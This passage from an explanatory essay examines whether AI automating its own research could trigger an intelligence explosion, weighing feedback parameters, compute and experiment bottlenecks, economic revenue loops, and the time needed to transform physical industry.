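
They also cite a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research group Forethought, and earlier work by Erdil and others, as evidence that software progress has not historically accelerated when the number of researchers stayed the same. An intelligence explosion could still happen, but the acceleration would have to come from AI adding to the research workforce, which hardly happened in the period those studies cover.

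Even if r is above 1 when AI takes over research, it could soon fall. Some gains have a limit. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, better programming can at most double its speed. AI may also improve only the parts of training that are easy to test. Suppose two necessary steps each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by just under half, and further work on the same step saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to come in "growth spurts", in which acceleration stalls until AI can also help with the step that now accounts for most of the cost.

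### Experiments

The condition that r must exceed 1 assumes that software research needs only more AI researchers. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and better software doesn't produce more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training of its models.

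If labour and experiments both contribute to research, and labour accounts for a fixed fraction w of the effect, the condition for a runaway becomes:

r × w > 1

With Davidson's r of 1.25, labour would have to account for more than 80 percent, and with an r of 2.5, more than 40 percent. A 2024 estimate puts researchers' salaries at roughly a third of the cost of developing a model. If w were also a third, r would have to exceed 3, which is within Davidson's range but higher than any of the more recent figures above.

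AI could still speed up research considerably if the product of r and w were below 1. If r is 1.25 and w is 0.5, for example, each improvement in software leads to 0.625 times as much further improvement. Together, the original and further improvements would make software progress 2.7 times as fast as it would be without this feedback, but progress would still depend on a growing supply of chips.

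The fraction w might not stay fixed either. If AI researchers can replace many experiments with careful reasoning, labour could remain valuable however many researchers there are. If they can't, more researchers would soon be waiting for the same computers, and w would fall towards zero. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to use changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power to measure how easily each replaces the other. Cunningham and colleagues report that the results were inconclusive.

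More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given kind of experiment, so the same number of chips can run more of them. This helps most if small experiments reveal what will work in large models. But one of the studies in the table above found that software progress had been much faster for large models than for small ones. Many ideas may therefore help only at a scale that requires more chips. If so, an r estimated from years when training runs grew rapidly would be too high for a world in which they had stopped growing.

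An AI company could run the decisive test by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version in which managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### The last few percent of research tasks

Until AI can do every research task, how much it speeds up research depends on how well extra work on some tasks can make up for a shortage of work on others. Suppose there are 20,000 human researchers and enough computing power for 100 million AI researchers, as in the estimate of the first doubling, and that people move to whatever tasks AI can't do. The table shows total research labour as a multiple of what it would be without AI, leaving experiments aside.

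| Share of research tasks automated | Tasks can't make up for each other | Strong bottleneck (ρ = −1) | Davidson's best guess (ρ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 10 | about 100 | about 520 |
| 99 percent | 100 | about 3,400 | about 4,500 |
| 100 percent | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

With the bottleneck Davidson assumes, automating the last 1 percent of tasks makes little difference, because the amount of AI labour is already the main limit on research. If more work on one task can't make up at all for less work on another, automating the last 1 percent multiplies research labour by 50. An intelligence explosion could then begin very suddenly, when AI learned the last research skill that still required people, such as choosing which experiments to run.

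Much of this labour might be wasted while experiments remain scarce. In METR's simpler model, labour contributes so little that multiplying it by 5,000 makes software research only about 2 to 20 times as fast. In that case, how strongly tasks bottleneck one another matters less than how much labour contributes overall.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones studies the same problem for research in general, from software to cancer drugs. He assumes that a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines as well as it can. Under this assumption, he shows that making machines 1 percent better at the tasks they already do speeds up progress by 1 percent multiplied by their share of the budget. If machines account for 30 percent of spending, the gain is 0.3 percent.

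The machines' share of the budget falls as they improve, because the laboratory needs to spend less on the tasks they do. Suppose that machines can do half of the tasks and cost as much as people for the same work, and that research has the strong bottleneck in the table. Half of the budget then goes to machines at first. If they become 100 times as productive, their share falls to 9 percent, and research becomes only 3.3 times as fast. Even infinitely productive machines would make it no more than 4 times as fast. For better AI to keep speeding up research substantially, it must also take over new tasks.

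### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation in 2026 of whether AI was improving research enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measured AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Judging by past models, making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. With an r of 1, the acceleration sustains itself if those 6.5 points also multiply research effort by at least 2.7, or about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

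The actual gain appeared to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, this is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold even though the fourfold figure is probably too high. (The staff were describing a different model, Mythos Preview, so the comparison is loose.)

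Even 9 percent is probably an overestimate, because uplift measures how much more people get done, and research effort also includes experiments. If labour accounts for a third of that effort, a fourfold uplift multiplies the total by only about 1.6, or 3 percent per point.

However, an average can hide a recent acceleration. Suppose uplift rose from 1 to 1.5 over the first ten points and from 1.5 to 4 over the last six. The average would still be 9 percent, but the last six points would have added about 16 percent each. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising, and don't rule out crossing the threshold in the near future.

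The threshold is uncertain too. If software efficiency is improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is about 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point. The 9 percent estimate would then exceed it, but the 3 percent estimate still wouldn't. So the result depends as much on how fast AI software has been improving as on how useful AI is to researchers.

Their paper can also be used to estimate what share of its research budget a company would have to spend on running AI to reach the threshold. Existing data suggest that one more point on the index is worth as much as having 15 to 30 percent more AI workers. Research effort rises by this percentage multiplied by the share of the budget spent on running AI. Even if a point is worth 30 percent more workers, that share would have to be about half. If better software also let the same chips run proportionally more AI workers,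 as in Davidson's model, the necessary share would be between about a third and a half.

No company publishes this share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments. But it may be rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research computing power used to run coding AI internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

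In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and described it as a first draft. They didn't find overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck, and said they couldn't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. The calculation is therefore weak evidence about the future, but it suggests that the faster progress at AI companies in 2026 still depended on growing supplies of chips and people.

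### Feedback through the economy

Better AI can also speed up its own development by earning money. A company with more revenue can buy more chips for training and experiments, which leads to better AI and more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues build on a 2026 working paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, which gives a general condition for when several such loops together accelerate progress. Roughly, the strengths of the loops add up. If the software loop has a strength of 0.7 and the loops through revenue add 0.4, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates, even though neither the software loop nor the revenue loops would be enough alone.

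These loops are slower because someone has to build the chips, but they can remove the shortage of computing power for experiments. They are stronger if AI is already doing much of the economy's work, because revenue can then pay for new chips. If AI can do most AI research but firms elsewhere hardly use it, the company has to raise the money from investors who expect future revenue. A long research lead therefore makes an early explosion more dependent on software alone.

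AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than acceleration in all abilities. AI can learn quickly where computers can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics, but learning many other jobs requires data that is slow to collect. Scores on research benchmarks could then rise explosively while AI remained unable to manage a construction project. This progress could still spread to other work if it led to an algorithm that learned new jobs from very few examples.

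### From AGI to superintelligence

Davidson's best guess is that it would take less than a year to get from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially all cognitive tasks. AGI would increase the labour in software research more than tenfold, and people alone were already doubling software efficiency about once a year. He expected the first doubling after AGI to take a month or less, and thought a software runaway more likely than not. AI would also have been improving chip design and production for years by then.

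He says this could be slowed down if software has become much harder to improve, experiments need too much computing power, or training a new model takes months. If AGI turns out to be very easy to train, there may also be too few chips to run many copies. Even so, he expects superintelligence within a year.

That seems overconfident given the uncertainty about experiments. Suppose people alone would double software efficiency every year, and AI makes progress 2 to 20 times as fast, as in METR's simpler model. Efficiency would then improve by a factor of between 4 and about a million in a year. A factor of 4 is far less than the 300-fold increase in effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-3. If each new model also took four months to train, developers could fit only three full training runs into the year. They could improve existing models between runs, but the shortest timelines require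 AI to find a much faster way of turning research results into better systems.

If superintelligence followed AGI within months, there would be little time for trial and error. Safety research would also speed up, but it may depend more on slow experiments or human judgement than research on making AI more capable does.

### The spread into physical industry

Even superintelligence would take time to transform the physical economy. In the Full Takeoff Model, unlimited AGI raises GDP only four- to sixfold until someone builds more equipment. A superintelligence might design a better factory in an afternoon, but building it would still require steel, electricity and a site.

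Automated industry could nevertheless grow quickly once it began to reproduce itself. If robot-run mines, factories and power stations together doubled their capacity every year, starting at a thousandth of the size of today's economy, they would reach about 3 percent of its size after five years and match it after ten. If they started at one percent, they would match it in less than seven years. Electricity might be one of the slowest parts to expand, because almost every other industry needs it and power stations take a lot of equipment to build.

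Using AI for research in other fields would probably raise output more slowly at first than using it for production. The *Takeoff speeds report* points out that doubling the inputs to production doubles output at once, whereas doubling the inputs to research only doubles the pace of discovery, which can take years to double output. Over longer periods, new technology should matter more, because people eventually want better goods, not just more of the same.

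Opposition could also delay the physical stage or prevent AI progress from reaching it. In the United States, local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A software explosion could continue for a while on existing chips, but computing power can't grow faster unless communities accept more power lines and buildings.

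### What the order of events would change

If AI research is automated several years before the wider economy, GDP will give little warning of an intelligence explosion. The simple formula in the *Takeoff speeds report* implies an obvious warning, but it leaves out bottlenecks and assumes that firms use AI as soon as it can do the work. Under that formula, automating 5 percent of the economy's tasks adds 2.5 percentage points a year to growth, and automating 20 percent adds about 10.

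Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three. That is less than 0.3 percentage points a year, too little to distinguish from ordinary changes in growth. AI companies might automate most of their own research before economic statistics showed anything unusual, and AGI could arrive before most workplaces had changed much.

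In that case, the useful warning signs would be inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A rise in the share of research spending that goes to AI workers would be especially informative if software progress also sped up without a matching increase in chips. The number of lines of code written by AI would be a worse guide, because AI can write more code without removing the limits on experiments.

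If the lead is short or the order is reversed, large economic effects would come before AI research was fully automated. AI might, for example, take over much of the clerical work in insurance and accounting while people still made the important decisions in AI research. Governments would already have some practice in dealing with large changes in employment and output by the time research was fully automated.

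An explosion that started later could also be more abrupt. By then, companies would have bought far more chips, and many would be running AI in offices. When AI finally learned the last research tasks, companies could move some of those chips to research and start with many more AI researchers than if research led. They would also have more computing power for experiments, and a shortage of that is the limit most likely to stop a runaway in software.
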